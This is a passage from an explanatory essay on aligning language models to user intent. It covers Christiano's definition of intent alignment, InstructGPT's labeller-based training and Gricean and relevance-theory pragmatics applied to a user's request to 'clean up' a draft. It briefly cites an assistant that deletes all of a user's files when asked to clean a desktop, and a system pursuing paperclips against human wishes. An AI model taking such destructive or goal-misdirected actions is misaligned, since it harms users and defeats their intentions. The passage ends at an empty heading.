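# Communicative intention, pragmatics and indexicality in aligning language models to what users intend

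## What it means to align a language model to a user's intent

Intent alignment means that an AI system tries to do what its user or operator wants. Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude count this among their main aims, though they word it differently. The aim assumes that an assistant can infer a person's intention from their words, since it usually has little else to go on. Pragmatics is the study of how hearers use words and context to work out what a speaker means. Indexicals, words such as "I", "here" and "tomorrow", make this harder because their reference depends on who uses them, where and when. Philosophers, linguists and anthropologists disagree about how much of a speaker's intention a hearer can recover, and some doubt that there is always a definite intention to recover.

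A language model is a program that computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. Developers build it by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. To generate text, the program picks a next word, adds it to the text and repeats. Nothing in this procedure treats the opening words as a request. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) chose an example to show this problem in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The prompt, in French, asks for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, answered with three more story assignments, two about a child and one about a young man. This is a sensible continuation, since a page with one writing exercise may well contain others, but it doesn't give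 the user the story they asked for.

Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by training it further, using conversations and human judgements of which replies are better. The conversations are formatted as lists of messages, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explains that the model writes the assistant's messages. The user's intent becomes relevant in deciding what should count as a better reply.

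### Trying to do what someone wants

The definition at the head of this section comes from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment" for this property. The name is slightly confusing because "intent" here refers to what the system is trying to do, while developers use "user intent" to refer to what the user wants or means.

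Christiano models alignment on a human assistant who is trying as hard as they can to do what H wants. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to see that an action has a bad side effect, or see the side effect but not know that H would mind it. Christiano uses "aligned" to describe only the assistant's motives, so these mistakes don't make the assistant less aligned. An assistant who knew everything about H would make fewer mistakes and so be a better assistant, but would not be more aligned.

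Christiano explains the reason for this narrowness more clearly in his interview with Filan. His standard example of a bad outcome is a system that pursues paperclips while people want to flourish, and that is much more competent than they are. He thinks many of the problems caused by a well-meaning assistant that makes mistakes are less urgent and will probably take quite different techniques to fix.

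Suppose A believes that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H really prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of the claim that A is trying to do what H wants. On the *de dicto* reading (roughly, "of what is said"), A aims to do what H wants, whatever that turns out to be. On the *de re* reading ("of the thing"), A aims to get the particular thing H in fact wants, which is oranges. The claim is true of A only on the *de dicto* reading. An assistant who buys oranges just to earn a commission, with no thought for H, would be trying to do what H wants only in the *de re* sense.

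Christiano adopts the *de dicto* reading but allows that one could defend the other. On this reading, an aligned A would also try to do what H wants when deciding whether to ask H a question. Before asking whether H prefers apples or oranges, for example, it would weigh how much the fruit matters to H, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be. A could misjudge this too, staying silent when H would have welcomed a question, and still be aligned.

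Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise" and sees problems with two of its terms. It is unclear what it would mean for a machine-learning system to have a motive. He thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's motive with the objective its developers trained it on, since natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but that does not make fitness their motive. He considers "what H wants" even more problematic. He thinks that working out what the phrase means, in a form that could guide a system's behaviour, is part of the alignment problem, and that nobody will build a system that tries to do what H wants until someone has done this.

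### How "user intent" became a training target

Four years later, Christiano was a primary author on the paper in which Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing models they called InstructGPT. Those models are long out of date, but they show how engineers quantified "user intent". The stated aim was to train models "to act in accordance with the user's intention". This differs from Christiano's aim, since an assistant who buys apples for H when H prefers oranges has not acted in accordance with H's intention.

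The team hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, and worked in three steps. First, the labellers wrote model answers to some 13,000 prompts, most of which labellers had also written, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. Next, the labellers ranked between four and nine machine-written responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, about four-fifths of which came from OpenAI's customers. The team used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a labeller would prefer. Finally, the language model produced responses to a further 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model trained in the first step.

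The reward model learns by minimising a loss, which is the average of this quantity over all the labellers' comparisons:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,u) - r(x,v)\big)$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *u* is the response the labeller preferred, and *v* is the one the labeller rejected. The function *r* scores a response, and *σ* turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The loss falls as the scores of preferred responses rise relative to those of rejected ones. The formula represents the user only through the prompt *x*.

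So the outcome depended on how the labellers read the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues told them to do their best to infer what the writer of each prompt intended, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. The written instructions for the final evaluations define a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps with the task. It should answer "the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". "Football" should not be taken to mean American football. If an instruction is too confusing, a good output is a request for clarification. A polite reply to an email should not invent circumstances, such as the user being busy this week and free next weekend, when nobody has said so.

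The method worked very well by the labellers' judgement. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The frog prompt now produced a story about a frog. We can tell without asking the prompt's author that this second response was closer to what they wanted, and the same is true of a great many requests.

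The evidence is weaker for ambiguous requests. The labellers were not the users, and nobody asked the users what they meant. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller could interpret a prompt differently from how its writer intended it. The labellers could not see where a prompt came from or how the answer would be used. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, but they could agree on a reading the writer did not intend. Labellers marked 7.9% of the test prompts as unclear in intent. They could also skip the most obscure prompts, so the training data leaned towards requests whose purpose an outsider could guess. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the labellers' preferences and, through the instructions they gave the labellers, to the researchers' own preferences.

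The aim is still current. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should try to find "the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want", where principals are the parties on whose behalf the model acts, including users. "Most plausible" is more cautious than "the user's intention", and developers now publish fairly detailed rules for interpreting requests. But what a principal "wants" is no clearer in this sentence than in Christiano's.

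### A draft, and four things called intent

Suppose a user pastes a draft into a chat window and writes: "Can you clean this up before I send it to her tomorrow?"

There is nothing exotic about the message, and most people would know roughly what to do with it. Anyone who acts on it has nevertheless had to settle, or guess at, all of the following:

- whether "Can you" asks about an ability or makes a request;
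- how much "this" covers, if the pasted text includes, say, an earlier email from her underneath the draft;
- what "clean up" calls for, which might be spelling, layout, tone, length, or the removal of a remark that the user will regret;
- who "I" and "her" are and how they stand to each other, since a note to a sister and a note to a landlord call for different manners;
- which day "tomorrow" is, and whether anything in the draft, such as "our talk this morning", will be wrong by then;
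- who is to do the sending, which matters if the assistant has access to the user's email;
- what to hand back: a finished text, the old text with the changes marked, or a list of suggestions.

A colleague at the next desk would work out most of this without noticing, because the colleague knows who she is and what happened this morning. Mistakes can do harm when an assistant can act as well as write. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

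People use the word "intent" for at least four different things, so a reader who has answered every question on the list may still not know the user's intent.

One kind of intent is what the user means by the message. In the draft example, the user presumably means that the assistant should return an improved version of the pasted text in time for the user to send it. Philosophers call the intention behind such a message a communicative intention. The user intends to produce an effect in the reader, partly by getting the reader to recognise that very intention.

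The user also has a goal beyond the request, such as getting the recipient of the letter to forgive them, lower the rent, or agree to a meeting. They need not tell the assistant this goal, and may prefer not to. If the letter is angry, an assistant could correct every comma, do exactly what the user meant by the message, and still help to defeat that goal.

The user also has standing preferences, which existed before the message and will outlast it. Perhaps they hate exclamation marks, use British spelling, or would be hurt to find their one joke missing. They probably weren't thinking about any of this when they typed the message. These preferences are facts about the user, but it would be odd to say the user meant them.

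Lastly, a model could be aligned to what the user would endorse on reflection. After a night's sleep and a talk with a friend, the user might decide to halve the letter or not to send it, but they have not decided this yet and may never do so.

Askell and Carlsmith draw nearly the same distinctions in what Claude should attend to. A principal's "immediate desires" are what they are asking for, interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who wants the flow of an essay improved, they suggest, probably does not want its content changed. They distinguish these desires from "final goals" and from "background desiderata", which are implicit standards that the user might not mention even if asked for their goals. They also find dependence on the assistant acceptable in forms that the person would endorse on reflection. Ouyang and colleagues divide intentions more coarsely into explicit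 ones, such as having one's instructions followed, and implicit ones, such as that the output should be truthful and free of bias and toxicity. Including the second group stretches the meaning of "intention", because a user who asks for something toxic does not implicitly intend the opposite. The standard that conflicts with such a request is the developer's or society's.

The four also differ in how a reader could learn them. Users want readers to recognise what they mean, and usually choose their words to make that possible. They have no such reason to make their goals or preferences clear, and they cannot tell readers what they would conclude on reflection, because they have not yet reflected.

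### The recoverability argument

A sceptic can now put the worry about intent alignment in four premises.

1. To be aligned to a user's intent, a model must identify that intent.
2. The user has a definite intention, and it is in place before the model replies.
3. The model's evidence about the intention is text.
4. Text does not fix the intention.

It follows, according to the sceptic, that intent alignment requires something that a language model cannot have. This is the recoverability argument.

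Each premise is plausible at first sight. An assistant can hardly serve an intention it has not identified. People can generally tell when a reply to their request has missed the point, which suggests that they had a point beforehand. For the third premise, the sceptic can cite OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which says that an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or intent. (What it can observe may include more than text, such as a photograph from the user or a date the system adds to each message.) The fourth premise generalises from cases like the draft example. A user could write "Clean this up" to have the spelling corrected, or just as well to have the letter cut by half. The same words are compatible with several intended meanings, which philosophers and linguists call underdetermination.

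The strength of the premises depends on which of the four kinds of intent the sceptic has in mind. It is easy to grant that the user meant something definite by the message before the model replied, but much harder to grant that there was already a definite answer to what they would endorse after thinking it over. For the fourth premise, the order is roughly reversed. It is easier to grant for what the user would endorse than for what they meant, because words are a poor guide to what someone would think after reflection but a better guide to what they mean, since people choose them to convey it. Anyone making the argument should therefore use the same kind of intent in all four premises.

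A defender of intent alignment seems to need premise 2 as much as the sceptic does, because the model would have nothing to identify if the user had no definite intention beforehand. Rejecting premise 2 therefore means revising the aim, and anyone who does so needs to explain what the model should serve instead.

### If a misreading still counts as aligned

One quick reply to the argument is that premise 1 is false under Christiano's definition. A model that takes "clean this up" to mean "correct the spelling", when the user wanted a shorter letter, is like the assistant with the apples: it is trying to do what the user wants but is wrong about what that is. On the *de dicto* reading, a model can be aligned to someone's intent without identifying it, just as a person can try to find their keys without knowing where they are.

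This is useful because it shows that uncertainty about what users mean does not make intent alignment incoherent. A model can respond sensibly to that uncertainty, since trying to do what the user wants includes asking when the matter is important enough and the model is unsure enough of its guess. It also treats misreading as one more gap in knowledge, which people can reduce by learning more but seldom eliminate.

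The reply holds only for those who accept the definition, and developers often mean something more demanding. Ouyang and colleagues wanted models that act in accordance with the user's intention, and a model that honestly misreads the intention does not meet that standard. OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists the deleted desktop under "Misaligned goals", a heading that includes misunderstanding the task among the ways an assistant can come to pursue the wrong objective. (OpenAI has since revised the document, but none of the August 2026 changes described in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) affects this point.) Christiano would say that the assistant in the same case may have been perfectly aligned. If a developer promises that a model will succeed in doing what the user intends, the sceptic can replace premise 1 with the claim that a model must identify a user's intent to carry it out reliably, and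 keep the rest of the argument.

The definition also does not tell a developer how to produce a system that is trying to do what the user wants. The InstructGPT procedure rewarded responses that suited a labeller's reading of the prompt. When that reading was correct, a model trying to do what the user wanted and a model trying to do what a labeller would prefer had every reason to respond alike, so the rewards could not be used to distinguish them. If the labeller misread the user, the rewards favoured the model trying to do what a labeller would prefer. If people cannot recover intentions from text either, the difficulty that the *de dicto* reading removed from the definition returns in training.

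A system can also be so wrong about what H wants that it no longer counts as trying to do it. Christiano notes that if an assistant cannot recognize or communicate with H, it may make no sense to ask whether the assistant is aligned with H. A shopper who has no idea what H likes, cannot recognize a hint, and takes something off the shelf at random is hardly trying to buy what H wants. The assistant with the apples had a belief about H's tastes, and presumably would have gone back for oranges on learning that the belief was false. That responsiveness is a large part of what separates being mistaken about what H wants from pursuing something else.

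So a weaker version of premise 1 survives the reply: to be aligned to a user's intent, a model must be able to form some idea of that intent, and that idea must be responsive to evidence. Premise 4 then no longer supports the sceptic's conclusion, because text can be a decent guide to an intention without *fixing* it, and a model needs only a decent guide to try to do what the user intends. The sceptic now needs the much stronger claim that the words of a message, together with the draft pasted above them, leave a language model no better placed than the shopper who picks at random.

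## Communicative intention: what a speaker means by an utterance

The sceptic's claim is easier to judge once we know what the reader of a request has to identify. Philosophers usually start with Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957), which analyses what people mean in terms of what they intend.

Grice distinguished two senses of "mean", natural and nonnatural. In the natural sense, spots mean measles. Nobody means anything by the spots, and one can't consistently say that they mean measles but the patient hasn't got it. In the nonnatural sense, three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. The conductor means this by the rings, and one can consistently add that the conductor is mistaken and the bus isn't full.

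Grice objected to the theory that a sign has nonnatural meaning if people have learned to respond to it with a certain belief. People who see a man putting on a tail coat tend to conclude that he is off to a dance, yet putting on a tail coat doesn't mean that he is. He also objected that such a theory covers only what a sign means in general, not what one speaker means by it on one occasion, which may be different. Grice was inclined to think that general meaning derives from what speakers mean on particular occasions, though he knew this was controversial. For a request, what the speaker means on the occasion is certainly what matters. A user who asks an assistant to "clean up" something wants it to act on what they mean by the phrase now, even if people usually mean something else by it.

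### Grice's three clauses

To mean something by an utterance, a speaker must first intend to produce some effect in an audience, such as a belief. A spontaneous frown may reveal that someone is displeased, but it fails this condition because they aren't trying to reveal anything. Someone meets the condition if they leave B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect B. But they haven't told the detective anything, and the handkerchief doesn't mean that B committed the murder.

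The plan with the handkerchief works only if the detective doesn't see through it. Grice therefore added a second clause, that the speaker must intend the audience to recognise the first intention. Herod satisfies both clauses when he presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, because he intends her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that intention. Grice still did not want to say that Herod *meant* that John was dead, since Herod openly and deliberately let her know it but didn't tell her. Similarly, a child who feels faint and lets its mother see how pale it is, hoping that she will help, has not told her anything.

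In these cases, the audience's recognition of the intention makes no difference. Salome, for example, only has to look at the head. Grice's third clause requires the speaker to intend the recognition to help produce the effect. He illustrated it with two ways of informing Mr X that Mr Y has been too familiar with Mrs X: showing him a photograph of the scene, which fails the clause, and drawing the scene for him, which satisfies it. Mr X will draw his own conclusions from the photograph, even if he comes across it by accident. The drawing gives him reason to believe something only if he takes the artist to be informing him and not just doodling.

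To mean something by an utterance is, roughly, to intend it to affect an audience through their recognition of that intention. An utterance here can be a gesture or a picture as well as a sentence.

When a speaker makes a request, the intended effect is an action. You can get a miserly man out of a room by throwing a pound note out of the window, and he will chase it without caring why you threw it. Pointing to the door works only if he understands what the pointing is for. Similarly, a policeman can stop a car by standing in front of it or by waving, but he means something only when he waves. The user in the draft example is like the policeman who waves, because typing "clean this up" changes the draft only if the reader takes it as a request.

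Grice added that the audience's recognition of the speaker's intention must be a reason for their response and not merely its cause. If a man blushed whenever he recognised a particular grunt and the intention behind it, Grice thought the grunt still wouldn't mean anything, because the man can't choose whether to blush.

Someone asking for help with a letter needn't have thought all this through first. Grice denied that he was filling conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". People seldom formulate what they intend before they speak, just as they seldom do before reaching for a cigarette lighter. Even an explicit plan isn't conclusive evidence of intention, since a man may plan to throw a letter away and then find himself posting it.

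### Hidden intentions

The three clauses turned out to be too weak. *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts* (Strawson, 1964) gives a counterexample in which a speaker S wants A to believe something and arranges convincing-looking evidence for it where A is bound to see it. S knows that A is watching, but A doesn't know that S knows. Because A sees S arranging the evidence, A won't be taken in by it. But A will realise that S wants A to have the belief, will assume that S would not want this unless the belief were true, and so will come to hold it. S intends all of this.

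S has now satisfied Grice's three clauses: S intends A to form a belief, intends A to recognise that intention, and intends the recognition to be A's reason for the belief. But A thinks S is working in secret, so A doesn't take S to be telling A anything. Strawson concluded that S must have a fourth intention, that A recognise the second. He left open whether four would be enough.

Stephen Schiffer, in a 1972 book also called *Meaning*, argued that the four intentions are not enough. In his example, a host who wants a guest to leave sings in a voice that the guest can't stand. The guest can see that the host wants them gone and that they are meant to see it, but thinks the host is relying on the awful singing to drive them out. In fact the host is relying on the guest's pride, and expects them to leave because they realise they are unwanted. All four intentions are present, but the host has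 hidden the third. A fifth condition could require the guest to recognise the third intention as well, but then someone could build a case in which the speaker hides the fifth, and it is hard to see where this would stop.

One of the two standard solutions is to forbid the hiding directly. In *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, the philosopher Richard Moore adopts a definition from Stephen Neale that drops Grice's third clause and adds that the speaker must not intend the hearer to be deceived about the first two intentions. This excludes Strawson's case. It does not obviously exclude the singing host, who hides only how the recognition is supposed to work, so anyone who wants to exclude that case too must widen the ban.

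The other is to say that a communicator's intention must be out in the open between the two parties. Strawson hinted at this when he said his example would be closer to communication if it were clear to both people that everything was clear to both. Schiffer appealed to mutual knowledge, in which each person knows the thing, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Sperber and Wilson (2015), in *Beyond Speaker's Meaning*, prefer a weaker notion. A proposition is *manifest* to someone to the extent that they are likely to entertain it and accept it as true. It is mutually manifest when it is manifest to both people in an environment that they manifestly share. If two people are looking at each other across a table and one of them has just put down an empty glass, many things about the glass are mutually manifest, although neither person has worked through what each knows about the other's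 knowledge.

### How much mindreading this takes

Even without an endless series, the remaining intentions look demanding. Sperber counted the levels in understanding a simple act of pointing. If you point to a patch of earth to inform me that there are tubers under it, I have to grasp that you intend me to believe that you intend me to believe that there are tubers. Moore cites experiments in which ten- and eleven-year-olds tracked three such levels only slightly better than chance, and four no better than chance. Yet children communicate well long before that age. Grice worried that he had described a state too sophisticated for a creature without language.

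Moore replies that simple communication doesn't need nested thoughts. Suppose an early human has found some promising ground, but a companion some way off has the digging stick. Pointing at the ground will achieve nothing if the companion isn't looking. Jumping up and down may attract attention without making it clear who should respond, or how. The best plan is to catch the companion's eye and then point. Moore calls catching the companion's eye an address and pointing a sign. With the address, the speaker intends the companion to attend and respond to the gesture. With the sign, the speaker intends the companion to look at the ground. Neither intention includes a thought about anybody's thoughts. Moore argues that together they still satisfy the first two clauses, because someone who deliberately draws attention to what they are doing intends others to know what they are doing.

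The argument depends mostly on that last step, which Moore concedes may need "further selling". A critic could object that a speaker can want someone to look at a gesture without wanting them to recognise an intention, but would then have to explain what else the speaker was trying to achieve by catching the companion's eye.

Two related objections are that communicators must understand that beliefs can be false, and that they must make inferences too complex for developing minds. Moore answers that simple communicators can rely on a sense of what others are trying to do and what they have seen, and that they may manage only a handful of messages. For example, chimpanzees who know which tool another needs will respond correctly to an ambiguous begging gesture. Moore does not claim that all communication is this easy, and he accepts that deception may well require a concept of belief. Adults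 asking for help with a letter are capable of much more than this, but on Moore's account they can mean something without having an elaborate theory of the listener's mind.

### Meaning more than one says

Grice's analysis specifies what a communicative intention is, but says little about how a hearer identifies one. He took this up in later lectures. In Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, he started from the observation that conversations are usually cooperative to some degree, and that at each stage some contributions would be out of place. His cooperative principle tells speakers to make their contribution such as the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that point. More specific maxims fall under it:

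- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and (more doubtfully, Grice thought) no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes avoiding obscurity and ambiguity, being brief and being orderly.

Grice's maxims also apply outside conversation. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Grice required only that the two people share an immediate aim, so their ultimate goals may conflict. Each may want the car mended in order to drive off and leave the other stranded.

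The maxims matter because hearers assume that speakers are following them, or at least the cooperative principle, even when they seem not to be. This lets a speaker mean something without saying it, which Grice called implicating it. One of his examples is a letter of reference for a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. It reports that Mr X's command of English is excellent and that his attendance at tutorials has been regular, and then it ends. The reader can reason as follows:

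1. The writer has praised Mr X's English and his attendance, and has said nothing about his philosophy.
2. That is much less than the reader needs, so the writer seems to have broken the first maxim of Quantity.
3. The writer isn't refusing to cooperate, since in that case they need not have written at all.
4. The writer isn't short of information, since Mr X is their pupil, and they know that the reader wants more than this.
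5. So the writer must wish to convey something that they are reluctant to put on paper.
6. This makes sense only if they think that Mr X is no good at philosophy.
7. The writer knows that the reader can work this out and has done nothing to prevent it, so that is what they implicate.

Most readers would see the point at once, without working through steps. Grice allowed for this, but he required that an argument of this kind be available to replace the intuition. He listed what the hearer relies on: the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to; the cooperative principle and its maxims; the context; other background knowledge; and the fact, or assumption, that all of this is available to both parties and that both know it.

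The reference letter is a useful example because it is only text. The reader has no tone of voice or facial expression to go on, yet the meaning is unmistakable because the reader knows what such letters are for. In a report from an English-language course, the same sentence would be plain praise.

The "Can you" in the draft example works similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of a hearer who responds to "Could you close the door?" by closing it instead of answering "Yes". A user who has pasted in a whole letter is unlikely to be curious about the assistant's abilities, so the question would have little point unless it was also a request. The user could cancel that implicature by adding "I'm not asking you to do it yet, I just want to know if you can."

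The rest of the message supports further, less certain inferences. The user presumably mentioned sending the text because this bears on the request, which suggests that they want a version fit to send and not a list of comments. They also probably don't want a different argument or a new ending, since they didn't ask for either. A careful human editor would probably act on both inferences and be right most of the time.

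### Relevance as effect against effort

Sperber and Wilson thought that Grice was right about intentions but relied too much on cooperation. *Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) distinguishes two intentions in every act of open communication. The informative intention is to inform an audience of something. The communicative intention is to inform the audience of that informative intention. (Grice's analysis leads to a broader use of "communicative intention" that covers both.) Someone who quietly leaves an empty glass where the host will notice it has only the informative intention, while someone who waves the glass at the host has both. The audience understands when it recognises the informative intention, but whether it then believes what the speaker wants it to believe depends on trust.

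Sperber and Wilson drop Grice's third clause because they think there is a continuum between showing and telling. If a man answers an invitation to play squash by displaying his bandaged leg, the leg is some of the evidence that he can't play, and his choice to display it in reply is the rest. Many prompts also combine showing and telling. When a user pastes in a draft with three misspellings, the draft shows the assistant the misspellings, and the message underneath conveys that the user wants something done about the draft.

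Wilson and Sperber replace the maxims with a single notion of relevance. Information is more relevant to a person the greater its worthwhile effects on what they believe, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. In their example, Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, rings her host to ask what is for dinner. "We are serving meat" would be relevant to her, but "We are serving chicken" would be more relevant because more follows from it. "Either we are serving chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46" has exactly the same consequences as the second answer, but it would be less relevant than that answer because she would have to do some arithmetic to reach them.

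A speaker who openly addresses someone is asking for their attention, which gives the hearer reason to expect that the utterance is worth the effort of understanding it. The hearer can also expect it to be the most relevant utterance the speaker was willing and able to produce. So if someone says "I've already written a third of the paper", the hearer can conclude that they have written only a third. Even liars rely on these expectations, which is why Wilson and Sperber think cooperation in Grice's sense is common but not essential to communication.

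Their hearer therefore tries out interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first one that makes the utterance as relevant as expected. If the draft is full of typing errors, correcting them is the first reading of "clean this up" to come to mind, and the reader stops there because it gives the message an obvious point. If the spelling is perfect but the second paragraph is a string of insults, that reading gives the message almost no point, so the reader goes on to the next one, fixing the tone.

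This is a plausible account of how people read requests, but it is hard to apply in advance. What comes to mind first depends on the reader. A colleague who overheard this morning's quarrel may think of the tone before noticing a single comma. Wilson and Sperber treat relevance as a matter of comparison and not of measurement, so the theory seldom predicts a particular reading unless we already know a good deal about the hearer. (Later researchers have built probabilistic models that do attach numbers to competing readings.)

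Sperber and Wilson also doubt that what a speaker means is always definite. A passenger asks a railway official for the time of the next train to Oxford. If the official replies "12.48" in a neutral voice, they mean one thing. If they add a warning look, they may mean that the train is about to leave, that the platform is a long way off, or that the passenger had better run, without having settled on any of these. Grice had already noticed that an implicature can be an open-ended list of alternatives.

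"Clean this up" could be indefinite in this way. The user may mean that the assistant should fix whatever needs fixing, and have no view about the semicolon in the third line. In that case, an assistant could either remove the semicolon or leave it and still have understood the user. This is a problem for premise 2 of the recoverability argument, which says that the user has a definite intention before the model replies. What the user means is definite enough to rule out some replies, such as a translation of the letter into Spanish. But the premise is false if it requires the user's intention to cover every editing choice.

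### The request and the goal behind it

Grice also separates what a speaker means from what they hope to bring about by being understood. Suppose a speaker intends an utterance to produce an effect E through the hearer's recognition of that intention, and intends E to lead to a further effect F. Grice held that only the primary intention, to produce E, is part of what the speaker meant. For example, if someone gives a man information to get him to do something, the action they hope for is not part of what they meant.

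In the draft example, E is the assistant returning an improved letter, and F might be the recipient's forgiveness. A stranger in a copy shop could grasp E without knowing F. A close friend might grasp F but miss E, and rewrite the whole letter because they know the user wants to be forgiven, when the user was asking only for help with the spelling.

A user who suspects that the letter is too harsh might ask for a spelling check, hoping the assistant will comment on the tone. That user resembles the child who lets its mother see how pale it is. An assistant that checks the spelling and doesn't mention the tone has not misunderstood the request, though a perceptive one might have guessed what the user hoped for.

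The distinction matters for intent alignment because "what H wants" covers both E and F, while Grice, Sperber and Wilson explain only how a hearer works out E. Their theories give us no reason to expect that an assistant can infer a user's further goals from a request, unless the user has made them obvious.

### Meaning something to a program

All of these theories were built for people talking to people. Grice requires the speaker to intend an audience to recognise an intention, and it isn't clear that a person can intend a language model to do this. If not, a prompt is no more an utterance than a command to delete a folder, which works without anything recognising why someone typed it. Or it may be closer to a note someone writes to sort out their own thoughts, without a reader in mind.

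The main argument that users can mean things by prompts is that Grice's three clauses describe only the speaker's intentions, so someone who goes on talking after the telephone line has gone dead still means something by what they say. Grice adds that the speaker must assume there is *some* chance that recognition of their intention will play its part. Most users of an assistant seem to meet this modest requirement, since they leave out what they expect it to fill in and don't worry much about misspellings. On Moore's account, too, it is enough to produce a sign and address it to someone, and typing a request into a chat window and pressing "send" looks very much like doing both.

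The way people correct misunderstandings supports this. If an assistant cuts a user's letter to half its length, the user may well reply, "No, I meant the spelling." The user is reporting what they meant *by* their words and complaining that the assistant failed to recognise it. Someone who deletes the wrong folder and says, "I meant to type the other name," is reporting only what they were trying to do. Grice classed "meaning to do something" with natural meaning for that reason.

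However, Grice wanted the audience's recognition of the speaker's intention to be its reason for responding, not merely the cause. If a prompt produces a reply only in the way that the special grunt produces a blush, the user is triggering a response rather than communicating in Grice's sense. Pointing out that a model's output has physical causes doesn't establish the objection, since a human editor's work has them too. The objector has to show that nothing in a model plays the part that a reason plays in a person, and philosophers have not agreed on what would show that.

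Other users are quite sure that the program recognises nothing. People cannot intend what they believe to be impossible, so these users cannot have the intention that Grice describes. When they write "please", they are pretending, as drivers do when they plead with a car. Such users are probably a minority, but they were right about some earlier systems. Someone who understood how GPT-3 worked and wanted a story about a frog would have done better to type the first sentence, as text for the program to continue, than to ask for the story.

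A further doubt is whether a user can succeed in making a request to a model. Strawson's paper discusses the philosopher J. L. Austin's view that a speaker has not warned someone unless that person takes the words as a warning. Strawson himself proposed that a hearer understands an utterance correctly only if they recognize the speaker's complex intention. If a model cannot do this, the user has tried and failed to make a request, but they still meant something by their words, just as they would if a human reader had misunderstood them.

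So whether a prompt is an utterance depends mostly on the person who writes it. The same words can be an utterance when someone types them and something less than an utterance when a script sends them every night, much as a traffic light tells drivers to stop although nobody means anything by it at that moment. The recoverability argument does not depend on how we classify the doubtful cases. Even a user who is sure that the program recognises nothing has chosen words that a competent reader would take in a certain way, and wants the response that reader would give, so the model can still get the user's meaning right or wrong.

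### Words that do not fix what is meant

According to Premise 4 of the recoverability argument, text does not determine the intention. Grice, Sperber and Wilson all agree, and they would say the same of speech. Grice's example is the sentence "He is in the grip of a vice." Someone who knows English, but not the circumstances, can tell that it is about a male person or animal who either has a bad habit or has caught some part of himself in a tool. To know what the speaker has said, they must also find out who "he" is, when the speaker said it, and which kind of vice the speaker meant. Wilson and Sperber treat the meaning of the words as one input to an inference that can always go wrong. They write that the reading that satisfies the hearer "may well be false" but is still the best that a rational hearer can do.

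The premise is therefore true, but it is also true of letters between friends, which people usually understand. They rely on ordinary presumptions. Grice observed that we take speakers to mean what people normally mean by their words unless we have good reason to think otherwise, and that in doubtful cases we ask what would fit the speaker's evident purpose. For example, a man who calls for a pump at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. Listeners can therefore often recover a speaker's intention even when the words alone underdetermine it.

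So the sceptic can't get from premise 4 to the conclusion without showing that a language model lacks something that human readers have. One place to look is Grice's list of what a hearer relies on. The model has the words, and it has seen a vast amount of writing by people who were following the maxims or openly breaking them, but it has much less of the context than a colleague at the next desk. The last item on the list, what each party takes the other to know, may cause the most trouble in practice. A user who explained the quarrel to the assistant last week may assume that it remembers, when it has only today's message to go on.

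## How a hearer infers what was meant

Words that fit several meanings can still be good evidence for one of them, if the hearer has some idea of how speakers choose their words. Computer scientists and psychologists have turned this idea into programs and equations, which are much cruder than a human reader but show exactly what a hearer has to assume.

### Recognising a plan

Some early programs treated a request as a step in a plan and tried to reconstruct the rest of the plan. Perrault and Allen's 1980 paper *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* described a program that played the clerk at a railway station's information desk. It used rules of plausible inference, such as that someone who wants to perform an action plausibly wants its effects.

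Perrault and Allen identified two ways in which a hearer might answer "Can you tell me the secret?" by telling it. The hearer might take the question at face value, guess that the speaker would like to know the secret, and decide to be helpful. Or the hearer might recognise that the speaker intended them to work this out and respond by telling, which makes the question a request. The hearer identifies a communicative intention only in the second case.

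A hearer can sometimes use the same kind of inference to work out a speaker's further goal. *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue* (Blaylock, 2001) describes an exchange typical of those Allen studied at a Toronto station. A traveller asks when the Montreal train leaves, and the clerk replies, "3:15 at gate 7." The traveller didn't ask about the gate, but the clerk presumably realised that the traveller planned to board the train and would need to find the gate.

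A clerk can do this because people at an information desk have a limited set of goals. Someone who wants a letter cleaned up might have almost any goal. Several of the program's rules could apply at once, none guaranteed a correct conclusion, and the program used rough ratings of plausibility to choose between them. Blaylock reports that the number of possible plans made the approach unworkable in larger domains. (Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* sets out a rival view, on which successful interaction doesn't depend on reliably recognising intent.)

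### Probabilities for competing readings

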